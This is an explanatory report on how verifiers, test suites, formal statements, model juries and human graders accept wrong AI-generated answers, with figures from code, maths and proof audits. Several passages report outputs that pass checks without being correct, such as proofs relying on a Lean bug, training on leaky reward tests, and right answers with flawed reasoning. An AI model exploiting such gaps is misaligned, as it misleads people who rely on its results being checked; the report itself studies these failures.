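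A strong generator fails mainly on hard problems, which could distort a comparison with a weaker one. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues computed the true-negative rate only on problems where every generator had given at least one wrong answer. For maths with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the true-negative rate was 0.68 on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 on answers by Qwen3-32B, so the false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Nearly all verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects, while the true-positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators. A verifier that accepts 83% of wrong answers and almost every right one is little help in choosing between them.

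The researchers' explanation is that weak generators make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution reads well throughout. A separate language model that looked for surface errors found fewer in the answers of stronger generators.

Verification can help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 181 fairly easy maths problems with GPT-4o as the verifier. Before verification, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. Among the answers the verifier accepted, the gap was 2.5 points.

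### Why both findings hold

A stronger generator's wrong answers can be much harder to catch, even though its accepted answers are much less likely to be wrong. The table compares 100 answers from each of two generators, checked by a verifier that accepts every correct answer.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% |
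| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 4 |
| All answers accepted | 28 | 94 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 29% | 4% |

The verifier is four times as likely to accept a wrong answer from the strong generator, but the strong generator gives one-eighth as many wrong answers. In general, if p is the share of correct answers, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

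(f/t) × (1 − p)/p

Between the two columns, f/t rises by a factor of 4 and (1 − p)/p falls by a factor of 36, so the odds fall by a factor of 9.

The published rates fit this account once each has its denominator.

| Study | Rate reported | As the generator gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Stroebl and colleagues | Wrong programs as a share of accepted programs | Falls |
| Iyengar | Accepted programs as a share of wrong programs | Rises |
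| Zhou and colleagues | Rejected answers as a share of wrong answers | Falls, so the false-positive rate rises |

A stronger generator does not always have a lower error rate among its accepted answers. In the maths result from Zhou and colleagues, the false-positive rate was 2.6 times as high for the stronger generator. If both generators have the same true-positive rate, the stronger one has a lower error rate among accepted answers only if its odds of being right are more than 2.6 times as high. For example, if the weaker one is right half the time, the stronger one must be right more than 72% of the time.

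On a problem that both generators find equally hard, a larger share of the stronger one's accepted answers are wrong. For example, if both are right 5% of the time, the false-positive rates in the table imply that 66% of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 88% of the strong generator's. Users who give a stronger model harder problems may therefore see its selected error rate rise.

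Whether a false-positive rate is small depends on how often the generator succeeds. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) used stored samples to study how to divide a budget of attempts among many problems. One method, given a verifier and a related model's results on the same problems, raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Such gains survived when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but nearly vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. If a generator succeeds 5% of the time, a false-positive rate of 5% makes about half of the accepted answers wrong.

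### Fixes for real software bugs

The same question arises with larger programs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. The model could run the tests in each software project but not the benchmark's hidden tests. Its fixes passed the hidden tests on 425 of the bugs (85.0%).

A language-model auditor then wrote new tests to try to show that each of these fixes was wrong. A test counted against a fix only if the fix failed it and the benchmark's reference fix passed. After this audit, 58.2% of the 500 bugs still had an accepted fix. The 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 bugs, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a share of the fixes that passed the hidden tests. The auditor overturned 134 of those 425 fixes, or 31.5%.

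The model submitted one fix per bug, so this is the error rate among accepted answers without repeated sampling, which would probably raise it. The audit may wrongly reject a fix because it differs from the reference on an input for which the bug report does not specify the behaviour. It may also miss mistakes in the fixes it passes.

Ma and colleagues also wrote a *formal specification* for each bug, a precise statement of what the corrected code must do. Software can try to prove that a program meets the specification on every permitted input. One bug report concerns a histogram that runs off the edge of its plot. The specification for the fix requires that the computed frame contain every point of the graph and that each side touch an outermost point.

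To reject specifications that were too loose, Ma and colleagues required the proof to fail on the code from before the fix and on most of the altered versions they made by slightly changing the correct code. Language-model auditors also looked for incorrect programs that would pass each specification and correct ones that would fail it.

In another experiment, the model received the correct specification before it started. With formal specifications, its fixes passed the hidden tests for 94–96% of the bugs, depending on the proof software. When Ma and colleagues also required a proof and agreement among auditors that the proved code matched the submitted fix, the pass rate fell by only 0.9 points on average. With the specification in structured English, 97.8% of fixes passed the hidden tests, but 80.0% also survived the adversarial audit.

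Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that the tests leave. The experiment supports this less firmly than it appears to. The model had the formal specification and the proof software while it worked, so the specification was no longer a held-back check. The final check was also a proof for one group of fixes and a search for counterexamples for the other. Running the same search on the formally proved fixes would make the comparison fairer.

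### When the stricter check rejects correct programs

Extended tests contain mistakes too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by rewarding programs that passed the original MBPP tests, about 3 per task, and checked the rewarded programs against extended tests, which average 105 per task. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests, only 1,342 (48%) were verifiably wrong under written rules approved by a human reviewer. The rest failed because the extended tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow, or because the programs followed a different convention from the reference solution or ran into a time limit.

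For two other small models, the verified share was 45% and 63%. These figures depend on how carefully the reviewer checks. The share for the first model fell from 69% to 60% and then 48% as Zhang added rules that could only remove programs from the verified group. The false alarms came mostly from a few tasks, and weighting tasks equally instead of programs raises the verified share to 81%.

Real weaknesses in the original tests were also concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On the 77 training tasks with such a program, 46% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extended tests, compared with 2% on the other 173 tasks.

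Wrongful rejections distort measurements more for strong generators, because they produce more correct programs for a faulty test to reject. In the example with two generators, suppose the extended tests reject 3% of correct programs at random.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 11% | 53% |
| True share of accepted answers that are wrong | 29% | 4% |
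| Measured share of accepted answers that are wrong | 31% | 7% |

The measured values are slightly too high for the weak generator. The measured error share for the strong generator is more than 1.5 times the true share.

Stroebl and colleagues removed many suspect tasks before counting. They dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program from every model that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because a comparison function crashed on very large numbers. They dropped another 29 MBPP tasks and 14 HumanEval tasks because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This can happen because the original and extended sets share no tests on 313 of 378 MBPP tasks, as Zhang found. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks, which include the ones Stroebl and colleagues removed. Faulty extended tests may therefore account for part of the 31%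 rate for GPT-4o, though probably not for the rise across all 17 models.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a system for training software agents, strengthened tests under two conditions meant to prevent wrongful rejections. The reference fix had to keep passing, and every added check had to follow from the bug report or from established public behaviour, so that a test could not require the reference fix's particular implementation. It repaired 4,909 of 5,351 suites that were too loose. An agent trained on the repaired suites scored 59.1 after 200 training steps, while an otherwise identical agent trained on the original suites reached no more than 55.5 by step 350. The gain suggests that the new checks mostly caught real errors, since widespread wrongful rejections would probably have hurt training.

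A stricter check that consists of fixed tests, such as a longer test suite, can also miss errors that a targeted search would find. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look for inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. They found that the agent could expose wrong programs that benchmark test suites had accepted. When they chose among 64 candidates by running them all on the same inputs and favouring the most common outputs, the agent's inputs worked better than the benchmark's own on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. On two other benchmarks, the agent's inputs did slightly worse than the official ones but much better than random inputs.

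### Formal statements that miss the intended problem

Even a proof checker can accept a valid proof that fails to solve the intended problem. In Lean, a widely used system for writing formal mathematics, a small core program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes its formal statement. The kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the problem originally posed in words.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mismatches in five sets of Lean problems. Its automated checks covered 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems, and raised 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that the statement was unprovable or true for trivial reasons. Several versions are copies of the same set, so the totals count some problems more than once and do not give an error rate.

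Some of the faults are easy to overlook. One linear-algebra statement omits the condition that the space has finite dimension. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 as 0, so a formula can change meaning without an error message. A combinatorics statement has contradictory assumptions, so it can be proved without any combinatorics, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Faults of this kind can lower scores by making a statement unprovable or raise them by making it too weak, and only the weakened statements produce false positives. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two proving models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, some statements were weaker than intended, and correcting them lowered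 the pass rates of the models tested.

A search for proofs can find an accidental weakness that the people who wrote the formal statement missed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, a proving system from Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 from a collection of Paul Erdős's questions. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. The software around the kernel can also fail. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug in one command allowed proofs to appear successful although the kernel had not checked them in the ordinary way. At least three proofs reported by the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

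Formal tools can help find some kinds of faulty statements more easily than others. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified software, lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that the task itself is faulty. The agent can prove that the reference program violates the specification, which exposes a bug in that program. It can also prove that no program could satisfy a requirement, or that several requirements contradict one another, which exposes a faulty specification. None of these proofs can reveal that a specification is too weak and leaves out part of the intended behaviour, because a program can still satisfy it.

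Omissions are the more common fault when models write their own specifications. Ma, Mikek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications from only the bug reports and the projects' code, and 56% of the specifications passed an audit by three language-model judges. The main fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the bug report required. Among fixes that passed the hidden tests, about half of the model's own specifications failed the audit. A proof that code meets a specification written by the same model is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof against an independently checked specification.

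*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) measured how often automatic checkers approve a formal statement that does not match its source. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged statements with known labels. Of the statements it accepted, 15.7% were wrong in a set of formulas about special mathematical functions, compared with 4.4% in a set of graduate-level problems. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong statements it accepted, was almost the same on both sets, at 9.7% and 9.4%. Most of the gap between 15.7% and 4.4% arose because the first set had a larger share of wrong statements (289 of 471, compared with 106 of 351).

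Mei and Douglas built a stricter checker that combines two judgments by language models with numerical tests and a search for contradictory assumptions. Of the statements it accepted, 4.8% were wrong in the first set and 1.9% in the second. It rejected 45% of the statements labelled correct in the first set and 38% in the second, compared with 18% and 11% for GPT-5.5 alone. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because experts who reviewed the checker's warnings found 61 defective statements among those labelled correct in the graduate-level set.

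## Human audits of accepted solutions

A longer test suite still applies a fixed procedure, whereas a person reading a solution can also notice that the right number came from a guess, that the answer key is wrong, or that a valid proof answers a different question from the intended one.

The result of an audit depends on how the auditors choose and grade the sample. The sample should be random, because auditors who pick answers themselves may favour odd-looking ones. Graders should not know how the search arrived at an answer, because they may read it more suspiciously if they know it took eight attempts. They also need a written rule for what counts as wrong that covers correct answers with invalid reasoning.

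### Errors by number of attempts

Rao and colleagues tested whether answers that took more attempts to find are wrong more often. The open model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each maths problem, and the verifier compared each final answer with the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by when the verifier first accepted a solution. In the 2-attempt group, the verifier accepted one of the first two solutions and rejected the other. In the 3–4 group, it rejected the first two and accepted at least one of the next two. In the 5–8 group, it rejected the first four and accepted at least one of the next four.

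The researchers drew 100 accepted solutions at random from each group. Three mathematicians with PhDs graded them, one per solution, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models also judged 1,000 accepted solutions from each group. The table shows the share that each grader marked wrong.

| First acceptance | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
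|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 attempts | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 attempts | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With only 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be. The error rate rises with the number of attempts, as the researchers' proposition on late acceptances predicts, but less steeply than it would if the verifier had the same false-positive rate on every problem.

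The two language models found the same order as the mathematicians but much lower error rates. The DeepSeek model marked about half as many solutions wrong as the mathematicians did, and the Qwen model about a quarter as many. If the mathematicians were right, an audit that relied on either model would have detected the trend but badly understated the error rate. The models were instructed to fail any solution with a material error, an unjustified jump or a right answer without a reliable derivation. Rao and colleagues print those instructions but no separate rule for the mathematicians, so different standards may explain part of the gap. Each solution had only one human grader, so it is also unknown how often two mathematicians would have agreed.

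The 28% error rate for the 2-attempt group doesn't cover everything the verifier accepted quickly, because the group excludes problems on which the verifier accepted both of the first two solutions. These are probably the easiest problems. Calculating an overall selected error rate would also require the error rate on those problems and the number of problems in each group.

One of the researchers' printed examples has faults in both the answer key and the solutions. The problem asks for a, the integer part of √2, and 1/b, where b is the decimal part. The key gives only √2 + 1 and omits a. One accepted solution from a Llama model's 16 attempts calculates 1/b as 2.42, continues with several lines of unrelated words, and then gives 2.414 as the final answer. The verifier accepted it because 2.414 matches √2 + 1 to three decimal places.

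### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Wang and colleagues audited the same kind of verifier with more generators and more kinds of search. They used three general-purpose Llama models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5 to 72 billion), which specialise in mathematics. The problems were 100 from MATH-500, 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2022 to 2024, and 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

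Two of the search methods chose among finished solutions, one using best-of-N with a reward model and the other using a vote weighted by reward score. For the vote, annotators read the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer. Two other methods built solutions step by step, using a process reward model to choose which partial solutions to extend.

Wang and colleagues compared automatic accuracy, which requires only a matching final answer, with manual accuracy, which also requires sound reasoning. Both generally rose as the number of candidates grew towards 256, but a gap remained at every size, since some solutions with matching answers had flawed reasoning. This is compatible with the rising error rates that Rao and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy over all problems, including easy ones that the generator solves at once, whereas Rao and colleagues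 separated out the problems that took many attempts.

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 256 candidates, the share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the problem set. On the AIME problems, this share was higher for general-purpose models than for math models. A larger generator does not always give sounder accepted answers, since even the smallest Qwen model had a lower share than Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

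Some of the comparisons rest on very few solutions. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the smallest Qwen model that other researchers had trained with a reward for right final answers only. With best-of-256 on the 90 AIME problems, it got 27 right (30.0%), compared with 25 (27.8%) for the ordinary version. Of those right answers, 7 of the trained version's 27 had flawed reasoning (25.9%), compared with 4 of the ordinary version's 25 (16.0%). Without the flawed solutions, the trained version solved 20 problems and the ordinary version 21, so the apparent gain from training disappears. But a difference of three flawed solutions is too small to show that the training made the reasoning worse.

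The printed examples show how right answers can come from bad reasoning. One solution to an AIME problem lists seven steps, such as "Simplify the formula for Sₙ", carries out none of them and then states the right answer, 245. Another solution looks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1. It assumes that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives the right answer, 17. It confirms that this case meets the condition but never shows that no other case gives a larger value.

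A third example shows how hard it is to apply a written rule. The solution needs the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.847, but the solution calculates it as 3.318 and still correctly answers 3. Wang and colleagues list this as a calculation error, but their rule also allows annotators to overlook minor errors that do not affect the final answer, so two careful graders could reasonably mark the solution differently.

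The researchers also checked whether language models could replace the annotators. They compared the models' verdicts with the human ones on 453 solutions from their searches, using a score that falls if a model misses flawed solutions or flags sound ones. None of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, did well. In the internal activations of Llama and Qwen models, the flawed solutions were scattered among both the sound solutions and those with wrong answers.

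### When one right answer in N is enough

Many papers report *pass@N*, the share of problems on which at least one of N samples is right. This is the success rate search would reach with a perfect verifier. On the AIME problems, Wang and colleagues found that pass@N was much higher than best-of-N accuracy when they checked only final answers. The gap was much smaller when they also required sound reasoning.

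Right answers reached through flawed reasoning inflate pass@N more than best-of-N. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any sample matches the answer key, while best-of-N counts such a match only if it also gets the highest score. Suppose that on a hard problem, 1% of samples reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and 0.1% reach it through sound reasoning. With 256 samples, the chance that at least one matches the answer key is 94%, but the chance that at least one is sound is 23%.

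An earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues applies this criticism to the results of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), where pass@N kept rising with up to 10,000 samples per problem. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, it rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Among methods that had to choose one answer, the best gain over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. If many of the right answers at high N were reached by luck, even a perfect judge of reasoning would fall well short of 98.4%.

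Brown and colleagues hand-graded 105 solutions that one model had written to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. All 105 matched the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how often the model's samples matched the key and graded three solutions per problem.

| Share of samples matching the key | Problems in the group | Solutions graded | Sound | Flawed | Matched a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
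| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 solutions, 96 (91%) were sound, six were flawed, and three matched an incorrect answer key. Brown and colleagues concluded that correct answers usually come with valid steps, which a good verifier could use to find them even on problems that the model rarely solves. Users would also count the three solutions that matched an incorrect key as errors, which makes 4 of the 15 solutions in the hardest group wrong. The easiest group had no errors and contains 84 of the 128 problems. If search returned a random accepted solution to each problem, these figures suggest that about 3% of the returned solutions would be wrong.

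This is far below the 28% to 49% that Rao and colleagues found, and the number of attempts does not explain the difference. A problem on which 10–25% of samples match the key typically takes between four and ten attempts to get a match, yet Brown and colleagues found only 3 flawed solutions out of 30 in that group. The main reason is probably the kind of problem. Grade-school problems need only a few steps of arithmetic, so there is little to skip and faulty reasoning seldom arrives at the right number. Rao and colleagues used questions of mixed difficulty, and Wang and colleagues saw flawed reasoning become more common as problems got harder. Stricter grading by Rao and colleagues may also account for some of the difference. The low rate on GSM8K therefore does not show that the rise in pass@N on MATH came from sound solutions.

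### An audit of proofs for open problems

Problems with no known solution have no answer key, so people have to judge everything the verifier accepts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report such an audit in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked "open" in an online database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Aletheia's verifier, which judges proofs written in ordinary language, accepted 212 responses as potentially correct, and a team of mathematicians graded all of them.

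Most of the mathematicians were not experts in the relevant areas, so they first cut the pool quickly to 27 candidates, accepting that some judgments would be less reliable. A smaller group of specialists then examined those candidates closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

Of the 200 responses on which the team gave a definite verdict, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the correct responses (6.5% of all 200) answered the question Erdős meant. The other 50 relied on a reading of the problem that missed its point and often made it trivial. The selected error rate is 68.5% if a valid proof of the literal statement counts as right, and 93.5% if the proof has to address the intended problem.

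The verifier's false-positive rate was probably much lower than either figure. The verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong attempts, or 22%, if the 12 ambiguous responses are left out and the agent failed on all 488 problems for which the verifier accepted no solution. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is much higher because the agent rarely solved a problem. Nobody graded the 488 attempts, and if some were correct, the false-positive rate was above 22%.

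The 50 misread problems resemble faults in formal statements, where a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In most cases, the agent did not know the database's definition of a technical term and chose a different but legitimate one. In others, the website or Erdős's own papers contained a mistake. For problem 75, the agent correctly solved a non-trivial question that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts explained that Erdős's formulation was flawed.

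Only four of the agent's 13 successes appear to be new solutions. The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature, five of which the agent located and four of which it found independently. The number of apparently new solutions had been as high as nine before the team and outside experts found earlier work. The count depends on the version of the study. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives five new solutions and eight known ones, while the study's February 2026 version gives four and nine. Feng and colleagues consider none of the four new results enough for a research paper on its own.

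### Maintainers' reviews of code that passes its tests

Tests can also miss problems that an experienced programmer would notice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four *maintainers* (the people who decide which code changes enter a software project) from three of the projects in SWE-Bench Verified. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

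The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix, although they might have recognised some of the human ones. They saw each fix in an old copy of the project, without the automatic checks they normally use, and METR told them that the fixes had passed tests. METR asked them to review the code as usual but to ignore whether it came with new tests, an instruction that favoured the models.

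The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, and METR's figures imply that they accepted a little under 40% of the model fixes that passed the tests. METR used the 68% as a baseline for how strict or inconsistent the reviews were and divided each model's score by it, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

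The maintainers' rejection rate is not a selected error rate in the sense used for maths problems, because it can include fixes that work. Maintainers could reject a fix because it did not solve the bug, broke other code, was poorly styled or departed from the project's conventions. Much of the improvement in the newer Claude models was in code quality, where GPT-5 was markedly weaker than they were. On the same benchmark, Ma, Mikek and colleagues found that adversarial tests overturned 31.5% of a later model's passing fixes, which is closer to a rate of functional errors.

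As in that experiment, each agent submitted only one fix per bug, and repeated sampling would probably have given worse results. METR also notes as a limitation that the agents could not revise their work after a review, though human developers usually can. More recent models might give different results.

The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores appeared in all three projects. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this result is weak because it reversed in one project and shrank to an uncertain 4 points when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

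### Disagreement between graders

The 68% baseline shows how much human judgment can vary. The projects had originally accepted all 47 human fixes, but current maintainers would have rejected about a third of them. Many of the rejections were close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

Dividing by the baseline corrects for this only if the maintainers rejected acceptable fixes by models as often as they rejected the human ones, and never accepted a bad fix. If they accepted 38% of the models' passing fixes, the adjustment implies that 56% were acceptable. If they also accepted one in ten bad fixes, the figure would be 48%.

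Mathematicians also disagree about proofs. Of the five who graded Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051, four considered it correct and one did not. They disagreed over a step the agent justified by "standard comparison theorems", which four graders accepted as common knowledge and the fifth considered too loose. Debate did not settle the matter, and Feng and colleagues printed a solution from another run of the agent instead.

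Like faulty extended tests, graders who fail sound solutions distort the result most when few accepted solutions are flawed. If 2% of accepted solutions are flawed and graders wrongly fail 5% of the sound ones, the measured error rate is about 7%. Having two people grade some of the same solutions shows how often graders disagree. If the disagreement rate is close to the measured error rate, most of the flaws found may be grading mistakes.

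### Cost and outputs that are hard to grade

Human grading is slow, so audits are small. Rao and colleagues gave the mathematicians a tenth as many solutions as they gave the language models, because of the cost. Wang and colleagues used sets of about 100 problems to keep manual grading practical. METR's maintainers reviewed only half of the available human fixes to save time. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus when other reviewers rated their work highly. Feng and colleagues could not have graded an answer to every open problem, so they let the verifier narrow the pool first. Their longest task was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether the proof addressed the intended question, not checking proofs.

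Graders sometimes can't tell whether an output is correct, even when they have time to read it. Feng and colleagues marked 12 of the 212 responses as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. If all 12 were correct, 65% of the accepted responses would be flawed, and if all 12 were flawed, 70% would be. That range is narrow, but leaving out ungraded answers can hide a large error rate when there are more of them. Search is most likely to return a wrong answer on hard problems, which are also the ones the fewest people can grade.

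Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which reasons at length before writing up a solution, on the AIME problems with 64 candidates per problem. They graded only the write-ups. Of 69 with the right final answer, two contained errors, and in both cases the preceding reasoning was correct. But many write-ups left out essential details, which made their steps hard to check. Failing every solution with a missing step would have given a much higher error rate than 2 in 69.

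## Audits by stronger models and panels of judges

Feng and colleagues needed a team of mathematicians to grade 212 proofs. Developers who compare several versions of a search system may need thousands of grades quickly. Many therefore audit with language models, either a single model stronger than the verifier or a panel whose verdicts they combine.

These audits can undercount errors, because every answer in them has already passed one model and an auditor that misses the same mistakes will pass them too. This may partly explain why the two language models that Rao and colleagues used as graders found only a quarter to a half as many faulty solutions as the mathematicians did.

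Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 wrong answers and 300 correct ones. It accepts 100 of the wrong answers and all of the correct ones, so 25% of the accepted answers are wrong. An auditor then grades the accepted answers. The auditor also passes every correct answer, and its false-positive rate on the 1,000 wrong answers is 20%, so it would pass 200 of them. The audit's result depends on how many of those 200 are among the 100 wrong answers the verifier accepted.

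| Wrong answers that both models accept | Mistakes the auditor finds | Measured share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (unrelated errors) | 80 | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor's false-positive rate is 20% in all three rows, so a test on typical samples would not reveal the difference. The auditor has to be tested on wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

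### NVIDIA's audit of 300 olympiad proofs

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* contains one of the most detailed audits of this kind. The paper's system searches for proofs with three checkpoints of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. GA is the public release, SFT is GA trained further on examples of proofs and proof-checking, and RL is GA trained further with reinforcement learning. RL and SFT together act as the verifier.

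Three models from other companies formed the auditing jury: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model scored every proof from 0 to 7 without seeing a reference solution. If the three scores were within two points of each other, the lowest became the final score. Otherwise, each model graded the proof again after reading the others' assessments, and the lowest new score became the final score. The developers counted a proof as correct only if its final score was 7.

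They applied this to the 25 proofs that the verifier accepted and to 275 others from across the range of verifier scores. Each checkpoint had judged each proof eight times, which let the developers compare acceptance rules on the same proofs. Their published rates imply that the jury marked 177 proofs wrong and 123 correct. The table's last column is calculated from those counts, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

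| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% (17.9–45.4) | 22.8% (11.0–35.5) | 37% |
| RL, 8 of 8 | 12.4% (4.7–20.4) | 64.2% (53.8–72.5) | 33% |
| SFT, 8 of 8 | 4.5% (0.6–9.0) | 69.1% (62.1–75.3) | 17% |
| RL and SFT, 16 of 16 (the rule in use) | 1.1% (0.0–2.7) | 81.3% (75.8–85.0) | 8% |
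| RL and SFT, 14 of 16 | 17.0% (6.5–27.9) | 59.4% (48.4–69.0) | 38% |
| RL and SFT, 12 of 16 | 25.4% (10.5–42.3) | 30.9% (20.0–42.2) | 35% |

Allowing two dissenting judgments out of 16 recovers 27 correct proofs and lets in 28 wrong ones, raising the false-positive rate from 1.1% to 17.0%. The strict rule rejects four correct proofs in five, but these rejections do less harm than that rate implies because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it. The system can also still submit a rejected proof if it accepts nothing better.

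The strict rule works because RL and SFT make different mistakes. On its own, SFT accepts eight wrong proofs. RL rejects six of them, while GA rejects only two. Adding GA to the panel brings the total to 24 judgments and leads the panel to reject two more correct proofs but no more wrong ones.

The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 accepted proofs. Another got 6 points because of a minor slip with quantifiers. The last got 0. It relies on an invalid claim that columns can be permuted without loss of generality, and a counterexample refutes its final result. The three checkpoints had given both flawed proofs the top score in all 24 judgments, so no voting rule could have separated them from the correct ones.

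The developers warn that these rates are not estimates of *prevalence*, or how often the errors occur among all the proofs the system writes. The audited set contains many more high-scoring proofs from hard problems than a random sample would. In its first round alone, the search writes 384 proofs per problem, or 11,520 for the 30 problems. If half of those were wrong, the same two mistakes would give a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. The rates for the looser rules would also change, because those rules would accept an unknown number of proofs outside the audit.

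The 8% describes all the proofs the verifier accepted in this run, because the audit included all 25. But with only two errors, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 26%.

### How the jury compares with human graders

The audit treats the jury's verdict as the truth. Because the lowest score stands, the jury can mark a sound proof wrong if a single model deducts a point. It passes a wrong proof only if all three models miss its errors, but they may well miss the same ones.

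The system officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and human graders marked its proofs, so the verifier's judgments could be compared with theirs. The verifier had accepted proofs for four of the six problems, and all four received full marks. The system also submitted proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the verifier had not accepted, and each earned one point.

The developers later had the jury grade the best proofs in the pool. The jury and the verifier both gave a total of about 32 points, while the official score was 30, and the excess came entirely from Problems 3 and 6. The developers conclude that model verifiers have a "shared blind spot", since the two sets of models come from different companies and overrated the same proofs. But a difference of about two points on two problems is weak evidence for this.

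### Repeated verdicts and persistent errors

Asking a judge again helps if its mistakes are random, as when it overlooks a step on one reading and notices it on the next, but not if the answer itself is misleading, because the judge is likely to be misled each time. Both Nemotron errors came from misleading answers.

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q of being accepted in a single call, with calls independent given q. The distribution of q differs between wrong and correct candidates. A majority vote over many calls accepts almost every candidate with q above one half and almost none with q below it. Extra calls therefore remove the randomness in the verdicts but leave the errors on candidates the judge gets wrong most of the time.

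Let F₁ and T₁ be the false-positive and true-positive rates for one call, and F_k and T_k the rates for a majority of k calls, where k is odd. If the generator is right with probability p on a problem, the precision of the accepted answers is

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k)

This depends on the verifier only through the ratio F_k/T_k. Iyengar therefore proves that majority voting lowers precision exactly when

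F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

The vote has to raise the false-positive rate by a larger factor than it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers.

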